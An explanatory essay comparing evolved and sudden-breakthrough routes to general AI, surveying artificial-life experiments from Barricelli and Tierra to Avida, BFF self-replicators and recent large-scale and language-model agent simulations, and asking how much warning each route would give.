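# Evolved artificial life or a sudden breakthrough: two routes to general AI and the warning each would give

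## What are the two scenarios, and where do they come from?

General AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds human performance across nearly all mental tasks. Two scenarios for how it might arrive date back to the first decades of electronic computing. In the evolutionary scenario, people fill a computer with simple programs that copy themselves, and after many generations some of the descendants are generally intelligent. In the breakthrough scenario, a new method, or a system that improves its own design, quickly takes AI from limited to general ability. Which scenario is closer to the truth matters for AI safety because the two seem to allow very different amounts of warning.

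The evolutionary scenario might begin with a program of a few dozen instructions that only copies itself into free memory. Occasionally a copy contains an error. Most errors are fatal or make no difference, but a few produce a program that copies itself in fewer steps and so leaves more descendants. Memory soon fills, and the programs then compete for room. If their environment is rich enough, programs that can detect a neighbour may begin to leave more descendants, and later so may those that can anticipate what a neighbour will do. Nobody designs these abilities, and perhaps nobody could identify the generation in which they first amounted to general intelligence. Programs that copy themselves with errors and compete for memory, processor time or simulated food are called digital organisms. They belong to the field of artificial life, which studies and builds systems, here software, that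 behave like living things.

The breakthrough scenario starts from AI that does some mental tasks well and others badly. Then a research group finds an idea that the field had lacked, perhaps one that runs on computers the group already owns, and within months its system can learn almost any job that a person can. Or the system becomes good enough at AI research to design a better system, which then designs a better one. A discontinuity is a jump in a measured ability far above its earlier trend. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and it may be slow or fast. AI could reach human level without a discontinuity and then take off in weeks, or it could jump to human level and stay there for decades.

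### Evolution, and who decides what survives

*Digital Genesis* (Taylor, Dorin and Korb, 2015) names three features that a population needs for Darwin's argument to apply: variation, differential reproduction and inheritance. For programs it is convenient to count four conditions. The programs replicate, the copies vary, each copy inherits its parent's peculiarities, including accidental ones, and selection operates, so that some peculiarities lead to more copies than others. This process doesn't depend on cells or DNA, and its effects compound. A variant that leaves 1 per cent more descendants per generation than its rival doubles its numbers relative to that rival in about 70 generations.

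Selection needs a standard, usually called the fitness function, that decides which variants reproduce. People can set this standard. In 1950 Alan Turing described a method of machine learning in which a program mutates and a human experimenter gives it feedback. Taylor and colleagues recount that he tried something similar, apparently with little success. The zoologist Richard Dawkins later wrote a program, *The Blind Watchmaker*, that drew mutated figures on the screen and let the user pick which would breed.

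The standard can also arise from the environment without anyone writing it down. A caption by Kevin Kelly in the computer scientist Christopher Langton's 1988 report on the first artificial life workshop gives an example. Peter Broadwell had built a computer aquarium in which fish ate fish of another colour, grew, mated and died. One evening some artists changed its settings and left it running overnight. By morning sixty very small fish, all of one species, were circling the bowl in a school, a behaviour Broadwell had never designed. Langton reported that workshop participants had come to think the fitness function "must itself be an emergent property of the system", because rigid environments with prespecified responses produced rigid and predictable evolution.

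*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) makes the same distinction for AI systems whose parts, learning rules or conditions of use can evolve. In its breeder scenario, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, so they can change the criteria or stop the breeding if they dislike the results. In its ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment, and whatever copies itself well persists whether or not people want it.

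### Where the evolutionary scenario comes from

Samuel Butler wrote about self-reproducing machines and the evolution of machine intelligence, most fully in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), which Taylor treats as central to the idea's early history. Rigorous work began in the late 1940s with the mathematician John von Neumann. He wanted machines complex enough to solve hard scientific and engineering problems and, according to *From Idea to Reality* (Taylor and Dorin, 2020), saw reproduction and evolution as a way to get them.

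A machine that builds a copy of itself seems to need a description of itself, which has to include a description of the description, and so on without end. Von Neumann solved this problem by using one tape twice. A building unit reads the tape as instructions and constructs the machine it describes. A copying unit duplicates the tape, without interpreting it, for use in the new machine, and a control unit coordinates the two. An accidental change in the tape therefore passes to the machine's offspring and to their offspring, and von Neumann showed how such changes could produce machines able to do more complex tasks than their parents. His detailed design required about 200,000 squares of a simulated grid for one machine and its tape. No computer of the time could run it, and he died in 1957, almost forty years before the first implementation, which was a simplified version.

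Nils Aall Barricelli, a visitor in von Neumann's group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, ran evolution on a computer in 1953, working nights when the machine was free. His simulation was a row of squares, some empty and some holding a whole number. He had first tried the simplest rules by hand on graph paper. A number *n* copied itself *n* squares along, to the right if positive and to the left if negative. When two numbers landed on the same square, a different number appeared there as a mutation. These rules had all the Darwinian ingredients, but he was disappointed to find that the numbers would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers". In *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes* (published in 1954, translated into English in 2026), he concluded that Darwin's principle was not enough by itself to start a process like biological evolution.

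Barricelli added symbiosis. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026), who have replicated his experiments, explain the rule in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*. A 5 in square 10 places a copy in square 15. If a 3 stood in square 15 one step earlier, the 5 makes another copy three squares from where it started, in square 13. Numbers now multiplied because of their neighbours, and groups of them, which Barricelli called symbioorganisms, began to reproduce as units. Some repaired themselves after damage. Others were parasites that could reproduce only when a host was present. Barricelli wanted what researchers now call open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new and more complex forms without settling down. He did not get it in worlds with one uniform rule, though a patchwork of different rules kept things going longer.

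In 1959 and 1960, Barricelli had his symbioorganisms compete at a simple board game, Tac Tix. When two of them tried to copy into the same square, they played a game and the winner took the square. Sixteen consecutive numbers in each symbioorganism encoded its strategy. In several runs, the share of symbioorganisms playing with any skill rose over the generations. Results varied, however, and in at least one run a parasite evolved and disrupted its host's progress. Taylor and Dorin report a later critic's objection that the game was fixed in advance and could not evolve along with its players. Barricelli seems to have taken this problem seriously. His last paper on the subject, in 1987, proposed that symbioorganisms should evolve membrane-like structures and so control their surroundings under the general laws of their world. Its title, given in Taylor's (2022) *Barricelli's final paper on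 Artificial Life available here!*, refers to symbioorganisms "capable of developing a language and technology of their own". This is explicitly the evolutionary scenario, though Barricelli was suggesting it to future programmers, not reporting a result.

The same year, Langton, who had named artificial life in 1986, brought 160 researchers to the Los Alamos workshop. There he defined the field as the study of "man-made systems that exhibit behaviors characteristic of natural living systems", and its method as working from the bottom up, with many simple parts following local rules and no central controller. In a later essay, *A New Definition of Artificial Life*, he argued that people can build machines which then reproduce by themselves and acquire purposes of their own through evolution. Worlds of self-copying programs, such as Tierra, followed in the 1990s.

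The roboticist Hans Moravec drew a different lesson from biology. Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, pointed out that intelligence had evolved more than once. Octopuses and squid have large brains and imaging eyes, yet the ancestor they share with vertebrates had only a primitive nerve net. Evolution tries many possibilities with limited resources, as engineers do, so he inferred that anything that evolved cannot be impossibly hard to design, just as birds had shown that heavy objects can fly. This is a strong argument that intelligence can be designed, but a much weaker one about how much work that would take, since it leaves open how many trials evolution needed. Two decades later Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, added that AI could advance by small steps through a series of useful robots, with "no great theories or insights" required,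 because brains had advanced through a chain of viable animals. He estimated that the capacity of large computers grew in a decade about as much as the largest nervous systems had grown in a hundred million years, though he granted that the way he matched bits to neurons was arbitrary.

### Where the breakthrough scenario comes from

The statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known version in 1965. He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever, in passages collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, in which better AI speeds up the research that improves AI. Good's argument is about takeoff, meaning what happens once the first such machine exists, and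 it leaves open whether that machine would arrive suddenly or after long, gradual progress.

The sudden-breakthrough scenario draws on the views of people like John McCarthy, a founder of AI research. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) reported that most AI researchers thought new fundamental ideas were necessary. He himself thought the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough, had people known how to program them. On that view, existing machines lacked only the ideas needed for general AI, and the last of those ideas might take effect almost as soon as somebody had it. He also expected that an AI system could eventually bootstrap itself to higher levels by thinking about AI. Moravec, whom McCarthy had supervised, believed the machines were hopelessly slow. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls McCarthy's joking estimate that two Newtons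 and three Einsteins were still missing. Five breakthroughs of that size might not bring general AI suddenly, since they could take centuries to accumulate and each might raise AI's abilities only part of the way.

### Two questions in one contrast

"Evolved" and "sudden" answer different questions. The first is whether people engineer AI or let it evolve, and the second is whether its abilities grow gradually or suddenly. Moravec's phrase "re-evolving mind" shows how easily the two are confused. The robots he had in mind come from laboratories and companies, and he took the sequence of small steps from evolution. Evolution, however, does not always take small steps that an observer can follow. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Nils A. Barricelli* quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson on the Princeton runs, in which dominant species stayed the same for many generations and then suddenly gave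 way to new ones of a different character.

| | Abilities grow gradually | Abilities grow suddenly |
|---|---|---|
| **Evolved** | Barricelli's Tac Tix players, in the runs where skill spread over the generations | A digital population that stagnates for ages until one mutation opens up a new ability; Barricelli's abrupt changes of species are a modest precedent |
| **Engineered** | Moravec's robots, which improve as their processors get faster | A missing idea of the kind McCarthy expected, which suddenly makes existing computers far more capable |

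The precedent in the upper right-hand cell is modest because a new dominant species isn't necessarily more intelligent. The line between the rows isn't sharp either. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, proposed that people should engineer an algorithm that then generates general AI automatically, which fits partly in both rows. Good's explosion could in principle follow from any of the four cells, if the resulting machine is good at designing machines.

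### Date, speed and foresight

Forecasters may ask when general AI will come, how fast the change will be once it starts, or whether anyone can see it coming. People often mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to the others, but the record of past forecasts is a good reason to keep them separate.

McCarthy declined to give a date. If progress depends on new ideas, there is no trend to extend, and in a set of slides he wrote "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." Good, whose scenario is the more explosive, thought that someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but that doesn't affect his argument about speed.

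Moravec based his forecasts on the falling price of computation, but his dates still moved. In the mid-1970s he estimated that the brain performs about a trillion operations per second and thought a crash programme could match it in ten years. By the end of that decade he was allowing twenty. He raised the estimate to 10 trillion in the mid-1980s, expecting a $10,000 computer to reach it by 2020 or 2030, and to 100 trillion in the 1990s. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected cheap machines to have the necessary hardware in the 2020s. He described gradual growth throughout, but he could not determine how much computing power was needed, his estimate of which rose a hundredfold, or how much anyone would spend to reach it.

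A slow process can also be unpredictable to someone who watches every step. Someone who inspected every generation of the Tac Tix runs could not have known beforehand that a parasite would spoil one of them. Langton held that prediction of this kind of nonlinear interaction is limited "not only in practice, but also in principle". Watching closely is useful for detecting what has already evolved, but it doesn't tell an observer what will evolve next.

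But a fast change can have a timetable. Moravec's crash programme would have wired together a million of the new single-chip computers for a few billion dollars. The computers available to AI researchers had stayed at about a million operations per second for twenty years, and the project would have multiplied that figure by a million within a decade. The jump would have been enormous, but anybody who read the budget could have known roughly when to expect it.

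## How far have evolving digital organisms got?

Digital organisms have evolved parasitism, foraging, fighting and simple computation. None that started with only self-copying or random behaviour has come close to general intelligence. In most of their worlds, new forms eventually stop appearing. Researchers disagree about whether the cause is too little computing power, poor design or a missing idea. The chances of reaching general AI through evolution depend on the answer.

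### Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray built the best-known of these worlds, Tierra, around 1990. He started with a working program rather than the numbers Barricelli had used. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes this program, the "ancestor", which consists of 80 machine instructions that Ray wrote by hand and does nothing but copy itself. It finds the markers at its own beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and reserves a free block of memory of that size. It copies itself there one instruction at a time and then releases the copy, which starts to run as a separate program.

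Ordinary machine code is poor material for evolution because almost any random change breaks a program. Ray therefore ran Tierra on a simulated computer, with a language of 32 instructions that tolerates such changes better. A jump in this language specifies a short pattern instead of a numerical address, and the processor goes to the nearest matching pattern in memory, even if that lies in another program. The simulated computer was also a precaution. Ray thought that programs evolving in real machine code might become viruses that were hard to eradicate, whereas Tierran programs are only data outside the simulated computer.

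All the programs share a memory of 60,000 instructions, which Ray called the soup, and the system runs each in turn for a short time. A program can write only to its own block of memory and the block where it is building its copy, but it can read and run any other program's code. The system flips a random bit in the soup about once every 10,000 instructions, and another about once every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. When the soup is about 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper starts removing programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom and move up faster if they generate errors, so old and faulty programs tend to be removed first.

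Ray wrote no fitness function, but his settings still influenced the outcome. Equal slices of processor time favour short programs, and giving longer programs longer slices can cancel that advantage.

One ancestor filled the soup with about 375 programs, and parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions. Ray traced how a single flipped bit could produce one. The marker in the middle of the ancestor, where its copying routine begins, differs in only one position from the marker at its end. If a mutation makes the two identical, the program measures its length as 45 instructions and leaves the copying routine out of its offspring. The offspring can't reproduce alone, but it also searches neighbouring memory for a copying routine, and if it finds a complete program there, it uses that program's routine to copy itself. Parasites copy faster than their hosts because they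 are shorter, but they can't replace the hosts. When hosts become rare, most parasites find no routine to run and the reaper soon removes them, which lets the hosts recover.

Hosts of 79 instructions that these parasites could not exploit then spread, though in some runs a 51-instruction parasite overcame their resistance. Hyperparasites also evolved. When a parasite runs a hyperparasite's copying routine, the routine loads the hyperparasite's location and length into the parasite's processor, which from then on copies the hyperparasite. The hyperparasites drove the parasites extinct. The remaining programs were closely related, and some evolved that could reproduce only next to others of their kind. Cheats of 27 instructions then evolved and exploited them. The University of Delaware's Messenger reports that the smallest program able to copy itself had 22 instructions and reproduced almost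 six times as fast as the ancestor.

Tierra is good evidence that exploitation and defence can evolve without anyone specifying them. It is much weaker evidence about intelligence, since the strategies that evolved are all ways for an organism to get copied using fewer resources or to stop others from doing so.

### Why the novelty stops

*Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes the usual course of artificial evolution as a burst of adaptation followed by stagnation, with the population settled on a local optimum, a design that no small change improves. This might happen in Tierra because a self-copying program can only become so short, and the world has no food to find or weather to survive. Programs can also exploit one another, but they do nothing except copy, so there are probably not many different ways to do this.

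Copying errors may also limit how long programs can grow. In Ray's longest runs, where the settings favoured neither short nor long programs, the dominant programs eventually grew from about 80 instructions to between 400 and 800. Two communities died out after their programs grew even longer. The mutation rate per instruction had stayed the same, so a program ten times as long picked up about ten times as many errors per copy, and Ray suspected that hardly any could still copy themselves accurately. Evolution towards greater complexity may therefore need more accurate copying as well as more time.

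*Cultivating Machine Intelligence* proposes a remedy in which units feed on one another's outputs, so the best strategy keeps changing. This may help, but Tierra's hosts and parasites already changed the conditions for one another, and that did not keep new adaptations appearing indefinitely.

### Measuring open-ended evolution

Ray thought that Tierra's evolution was open-ended. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) introduced a test for such claims, based on the idea that useful innovations last. Each genotype (a distinct version of an organism's inherited code) gets a counter that rises by one for every time step it exists. Diversity, *D*, is the number of genotypes present. Mean activity is the sum of their counters divided by *D*. Three genotypes that have lasted 10, 200 and 3,000 steps, for example, have a mean activity of 1,070. New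 activity is also divided by *D*, but it sums only the counters in a narrow band around the age at which selection becomes a more likely explanation than luck for a genotype's survival.

They find that age by running a "neutral shadow" beside the real population. Births and deaths happen at the same moments in both, with the same mutation rate, but in the shadow chance alone decides which organisms reproduce and which die. A genotype that lasts much longer than those in the shadow probably does so because it is well adapted.

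Bedau and colleagues distinguish three classes of evolution. Class 1 shows no adaptive activity. In class 2, useful innovations keep appearing but diversity stays bounded, and in class 3 they keep appearing while diversity grows without limit. They tested Echo, a model by the computer scientist John Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate according to inherited strings of letters. Echo never got beyond class 2, and with very low or very high mutation rates it stayed in class 1. They placed the fossil record in class 3, using one database of 7,111 families of organisms and another of 3,358. They suspected that no artificial system of the time belonged to that class. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* adds that Bedau had also applied the statistics to Tierra without finding the fossil record's pattern.

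The comparison was not quite even. Bedau and colleagues used a shadow to remove the effect of luck from Echo's results, but they treated any family's appearance in the fossil record as evidence that it was well adapted. They also acknowledged that recent fossils are more plentiful than old ones, which exaggerates the growth of diversity. Their formal definition counts a quantity as unbounded only if it grows at least in proportion to time, so something that grew forever but more and more slowly would count as bounded.

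Geb, a world of evolving neural networks built by Alastair Channon, later became the first artificial system to pass the test. Each organism's neural network, a web of adjustable numbers, turns what the organism senses into outputs such as actions. But *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) reports that the complexity of Geb's most complex individual grows only with the logarithm of the world's size and the maximum network size, so each tenfold increase in both adds the same fixed amount of complexity. A system can therefore pass the test with no realistic prospect of producing a mind.

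Researchers don't agree on what the test should detect. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes researchers who require only continual novelty from those who also require complexity to grow without limit. Packard and colleagues offered four provisional categories: interesting new entities and interactions, improvements in the capacity to evolve, mergers of separate reproducers into larger ones, and changes of meaning. They could not agree that these were the best categories, and they admitted that "interesting" is vague and subjective. But the word is hard to do without, because one simple model they discuss produces new entities indefinitely, all statistically much alike.

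The activity statistics have a related weakness, which Bedau and colleagues recognised from the start. Someone has to decide in advance what to count, but the most important innovation might be of a kind nobody chose to count. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) objects that the statistics also don't distinguish novelty that builds on earlier novelty from novelty that merely replaces it. This second objection is perhaps more serious for general AI, since an intelligent organism would presumably need many earlier adaptations that still work.

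### Sixty thousand agents and no reward

A much larger experiment tested whether more room and better senses would help. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, put agents in a grid world where they need water, energy and a building material called biomass. Each agent has its own neural network of roughly 10,000 to 25,000 adjustable numbers, which start out random. Agents have no memory, get no reward and learn nothing during their lives. An agent that collects enough to reproduce passes its network to its offspring with small random changes. The largest worlds had over a million squares and more than 60,000 agents, and ran for up to two million time steps.

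On a simulated beach, the agents that started on land soon died of thirst, while those in the sea multiplied. Some of the sea agents wandered ashore, couldn't find their way back and died, leaving their biomass on the sand. In a typical run without a compass, this continued until most of the biomass was on land and the population starved. In a comparable run with a compass, agents began to walk inland, eat and return to the water after about 150,000 steps, and by 200,000 steps they had cleared the beach. Bejjani and colleagues call this mining, and say it has occurred when the uneaten biomass on land falls at least 10 per cent below its peak. They ran each combination of world size and sensors four times.

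| Width of world (squares) | Agents at start | Compass: runs with mining | Compass: runs ending in extinction | No compass: runs with mining | No compass: runs ending in extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 512 | 8,192 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 | 2,048 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 | 512 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 64 | 128 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

Because four runs are few, Bejjani and colleagues added 192 more in worlds 128 and 512 squares wide. Populations in the smaller worlds died out at about 25 times the rate of those in the larger ones. Mining arose about six times as fast in the larger worlds, and a compass sped it up about 35-fold. (One sentence in the paper's main text says that mining came sooner in small worlds, but the survival analysis shows the opposite.) The team suggests that a large population is less likely to die out by chance and also produces more mutations.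 Aaron Walsman, who led the study, says in John (2026), *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*, that a small population is more easily "wiped out by something pathological early on". Results therefore varied little between runs in the large worlds, unlike in the small ones.

Vision had a similar effect. In an ocean world 1,024 squares wide, agents that could see the squares around them averaged a population of about 63,000, against 23,000 for blind agents. The sighted agents moved less, ate more and attacked less often, but they killed about 0.73 agents per attack, against 0.24 for the blind ones. This suggests that the sighted agents had evolved to hunt, but the evidence is mixed. In smaller worlds the blind agents sometimes killed more per attack, apparently because they crowded together in corners, where a random attack is likely to hit another agent.

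These abilities are real and nobody rewarded them, but they are modest. An agent that can sense its water supply and compass direction could mine a beach by following little more than a rule to head for the sea when thirsty. The researchers had also supplied eating, attacking and reproducing as ready-made actions, so the agents only had to evolve a way of choosing when to use them. Mining appeared even in two of the four smallest worlds with a compass, so greater size mainly made it evolve reliably.

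### Agents that start with human knowledge

Two projects from 2026 show far more sophisticated behaviour, but their agents did not evolve it. Each agent makes its decisions with a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of human text, so it starts out able to read, plan, bargain and write computer code.

In *TerraLingua* (2026), such agents live on a grid, gather food, exchange messages and die when their energy or allotted time runs out. They can reproduce, and their offspring inherit personality traits with mutations. They can also leave notes, which later agents read and revise. A separate language model, the "AI Anthropologist", analyses the logs without intervening. It labels the behaviour of individuals and groups and works out which notes descend from which. This analysis found cooperative norms, division of labour, attempts at government and branching families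 of documents. In one family, reports of first meetings developed into a detailed plan for sharing energy. In one run, some agents posted orders to report to a command hub, and others replied with manifestos calling for freedom.

The accumulation of notes is interesting because it shows innovations outlasting their inventors. The content of the notes is weaker evidence, since any model trained on human writing has many manifestos in its training data. The language models also stay the same throughout, so selection acts on traits and notes but doesn't produce the intelligence that writes the notes.

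In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) released six language-model agents onto the internet for about twelve weeks. The agents had memories, tools and a budget, and running out of budget counted as death. Spontaneous messages, defined as those sent when nobody had written to the agent in the preceding 15 minutes, came to dominate. The agents' independent output also became easier for a computer to tell apart, and the pattern of who addressed whom showed them taking on different social roles. However, the rise in spontaneity came after the researchers deleted an instruction saying that the agents had no independent goals and told them that they were artificial life. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of this change from genuine emergence.

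The agents did not support themselves either. None earned enough to keep running after its starting balance of $600 ran out, so the researchers gave them an allowance of $15 a day. One agent sold a book of its essays to a stranger for $5. Masumori and colleagues describe no reproduction or inheritance among the agents, so OpenLife is better evidence about how well existing AI can look after itself than about what evolution can create.

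### Complexity without ability

At the other extreme, the organisms in Hash Chemistry are patterns of coloured cells that do nothing except compete for space. *Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026) reviews this family of models and extends the latest one. In each contest, the computer picks two patterns and scores them with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns a pattern of any size into an arbitrary-looking number. The pattern with the higher score copies itself over the other, with some errors. Larger patterns can take vastly more forms, so there is nearly always a larger one with a higher score still to find. With 1,000 types of cell, for example, there are 1,000 possible patterns of one cell and a million of two cells side by side.

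Horiguchi and Sayama ran 60 combinations of settings 30 times each. They recorded how many runs produced a growing population, how large the replicating patterns became and how many types appeared. Patterns grew larger when they competed only with others nearby. More types appeared when the winner sometimes depended on which two patterns were competing, not just on each pattern's own score. When the winner always depended on the pairing, the patterns stayed small. In a much larger space, the model could shift abruptly into a state in which size dominated, partly because the computer chooses contestants by picking cells at random, so big patterns compete more often.

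The patterns grew and diversified, as many researchers want an open-ended system to do, but a thousand-cell pattern has no more ability than a single cell. This suggests that more space and complexity don't necessarily bring a system closer to intelligence.

### What is holding evolution back?

Digital organisms have evolved foraging, fighting, parasitism and simple computation, the last mainly in Avida, a successor to Tierra whose programs have evolved logic functions. They may have got no further because the runs used too little computation. Biological evolution had an entire planet and billions of years, whereas Bejjani and colleagues' largest beach run used one graphics processor for about ten hours. If too little computation is the reason, enlarging the same world should eventually produce new kinds of behaviour. So far, enlargement has mostly made known behaviours more reliable, and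 Geb's logarithmic growth suggests that further enlargement could add very little. But no one has run such worlds with anything close to the computation used to train a leading language model.

Another possibility is that the worlds are too simple. *TerraLingua* cites "thin" surroundings that leave little for adaptations to build on, and *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) lists large spaces of possible states, ecological interactions and organisation at several levels among the conditions that researchers have proposed. Ray found a small effect of this kind. A community that began with 20 sizes of host had eight after 30 million instructions, but when he added one parasite at the start, 16 sizes survived, including the parasite. To test this explanation properly, researchers would have to enrich a world while keeping the amount of computation fixed.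 *TerraLingua* can't settle the question because its agents started with human culture. A better test would be to give the same lasting notes to agents whose networks started out random and see whether the agents ever evolved a use for the notes.

Another possibility is that some principle is missing. Bedau and colleagues inferred that artificial systems lacked whatever drives the biosphere's continuing growth, but they didn't know what it was. López-Díaz and colleagues suggest mechanisms related to undecidability, which means that no general procedure can always give a correct yes-or-no answer. They tested several in networks of 100 simple switches, using a measure that is higher when a system moves among several lasting patterns than when it settles into one or never repeats itself. Some mechanisms scored well, but the best one depended on how the switches were connected and updated, and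 the researchers don't claim that a high score establishes open-ended evolution. The missing-principle explanation is hard to refute while nobody can name the principle. It would gain a good deal of support if the same change of mechanism restarted innovation in several stalled worlds without altering their size or richness.

More than one of these explanations may be correct, since a richer world usually takes more computation to simulate. Walsman said "We don't know yet" when asked whether a virtual octopus would require an enormous world or just a well-designed one. The answer also affects how much warning people would have. If computation is the obstacle, progress should roughly follow the size of the experiments, which outsiders could in principle monitor. But evolved AI could arrive as abruptly as McCarthy's breakthrough if a principle is missing.

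## Does evolution itself move gradually or in jumps?

Evolution can be abrupt even where no principle is missing. A mutation usually changes only a little of an organism's code, but a small change can give the organism an ability its parent lacked completely, and its descendants may then quickly take over the population. Digital organisms are best for observing this because researchers can record every ancestor of a successful program. The evidence from biology has more gaps but is broadly consistent with this pattern.

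### One mutation from a new ability

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to trace how a complex ability evolves. Each run started with 3,600 copies of an ancestor program with 50 instructions, 15 that copied the program and 35 that did nothing. An organism could earn extra energy, and so reproduce faster, by reading 32-digit binary numbers and outputting the correct result of a logic function.

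Nine functions earned a reward. The easiest doubled an organism's energy supply, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two numbers and gives a 1 wherever their digits agree and a 0 wherever they differ. Avida's language has only one logic instruction, NAND, which gives a 0 where both digits are 1 and a 1 everywhere else. A program has to use NAND at least five times to perform EQU, and the shortest version the researchers wrote by hand took 19 instructions.

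| Functions that earned energy | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

No particular simpler function was necessary for EQU to evolve, but EQU never evolved when none of the simpler functions were rewarded. The populations in the bottom row failed even though they tested more genotypes, about 21 million each on average, compared with 12 million where all nine functions earned energy. Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had biased the experiment by rewarding useful intermediate stages. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such stages and that the results in the bottom row confirm this.

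The last step was nevertheless abrupt. In 19 of the 23 successful populations, the first organism that could perform EQU differed from its parent by a single mutation, and in the other four by a double mutation. In one population that the researchers examined closely, EQU appeared at the 111th step in the line of descent, counting only offspring that differed from their parents. That organism had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed its ability to perform EQU. Nearly all of those 35 were in place before the final mutation, many because they served simpler functions.

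The lineage's fitness rose and fell on the way to this point. Of its 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The step just before EQU was a mutation that destroyed the organism's ability to perform the NAND function and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had the resulting genotype. Yet EQU depended on that mutation, because when the researchers reversed it in the first EQU organism, EQU disappeared. A harmful mutation came immediately before EQU in five of the 23 populations, and in three of those five, EQU depended on it.

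Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013), in *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones*, tested whether such cases matter in the long run. They ran populations in which the computer replaced every harmful mutation with a neutral or beneficial one. These populations ended up less fit than populations without this protection. In a blog post about the experiment, Covert reports that 50 unprotected populations, over 45,000 generations each, produced just 36 harmful mutations that later combined with others to give a large benefit. Of these, 11 were necessary for further evolution. Without them a population could stall for a very long time, and Covert says nobody can predict which harmful mutation will later lead to a large benefit.

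The size of Avida's jumps partly reflects the scoring. An organism with 31 of the 32 digits right got no credit, and the researchers set the reward for EQU at 16 times that for the easiest functions. Partial credit might have produced a smoother rise. But the dependence on many earlier parts doesn't come from the scoring, and it means an organism can have almost everything an ability needs and still show no sign of it.

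### From random bytes to self-copying programs

Lenski's populations, like Ray's in Tierra, began with a hand-written program that copied itself. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, began instead with random bytes. Their "soup" contained 131,072 tapes of 64 bytes each. A byte can take 256 values, but only ten are instructions in their language, BFF, and the rest do nothing.

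In each interaction, the computer picks two tapes at random, joins them end to end and runs the 128 bytes as one program, starting from the left. The instructions can move two pointers along the tape, raise or lower a byte by one, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and repeat a stretch of code. Because the program and its data share the tape, the program can overwrite either half, including the part that is running. After at most 8,192 steps, the computer cuts the tape in the middle and puts both halves back. The computer doesn't score the programs, and the number of tapes never changes.

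Most interactions scramble a few bytes. Occasionally the left half copies itself over the right half, so that one replicator and one random tape become two replicators. If the copies do the same to their next partners, the number of replicators can keep doubling, and 17 doublings turn one tape into 131,072. But a new replicator is often destroyed early, because its partner may overwrite it when it is placed on the right. When the researchers planted one handwritten replicator in a fresh soup, it took over within 128 rounds of pairing, or epochs, only 22 per cent of the time.

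Without any such help, replicators took over in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. To find out where they came from, the researchers labelled every byte, and the label was copied along with the byte. A soup starts with about 8 million distinct labels, and in a run without a takeover the number declines slowly to about 3 million. In a takeover it collapses, because copies of a few bytes fill the soup. In one run, the researchers traced the first replicator to a single tape at epoch 2,355.

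Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that interaction between programs, more than chance, created the replicators. Replicators took over about as often when the researchers switched random mutation off. Only three of 1,000 runs had a takeover in the first 128 epochs, so the initial bytes did not usually contain a replicator.

How long replicators took to emerge depended heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, replicators took over nearly every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, none emerged after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes long. A modified version of the language allowed a 25-byte replicator, but none emerged there either. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, constructed a system that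 can carry out any computation a computer can, and proved that it cannot support nontrivial self-replication. No general theory yet predicts which languages will produce replicators, or how soon.

### How much of it is luck?

Two members of the 2024 team have since helped weaken the team's explanation. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a test that detects a replicator directly, before it spreads. The test runs a program against random partners through five rounds of copying, repeats this several times, and checks whether at least 48 of the 64 bytes reliably end up in the right places. They used it to compare the soup with plain random sampling, in a slightly different version of BFF.

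| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Interactions in the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, every value equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, with the frequencies that the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |

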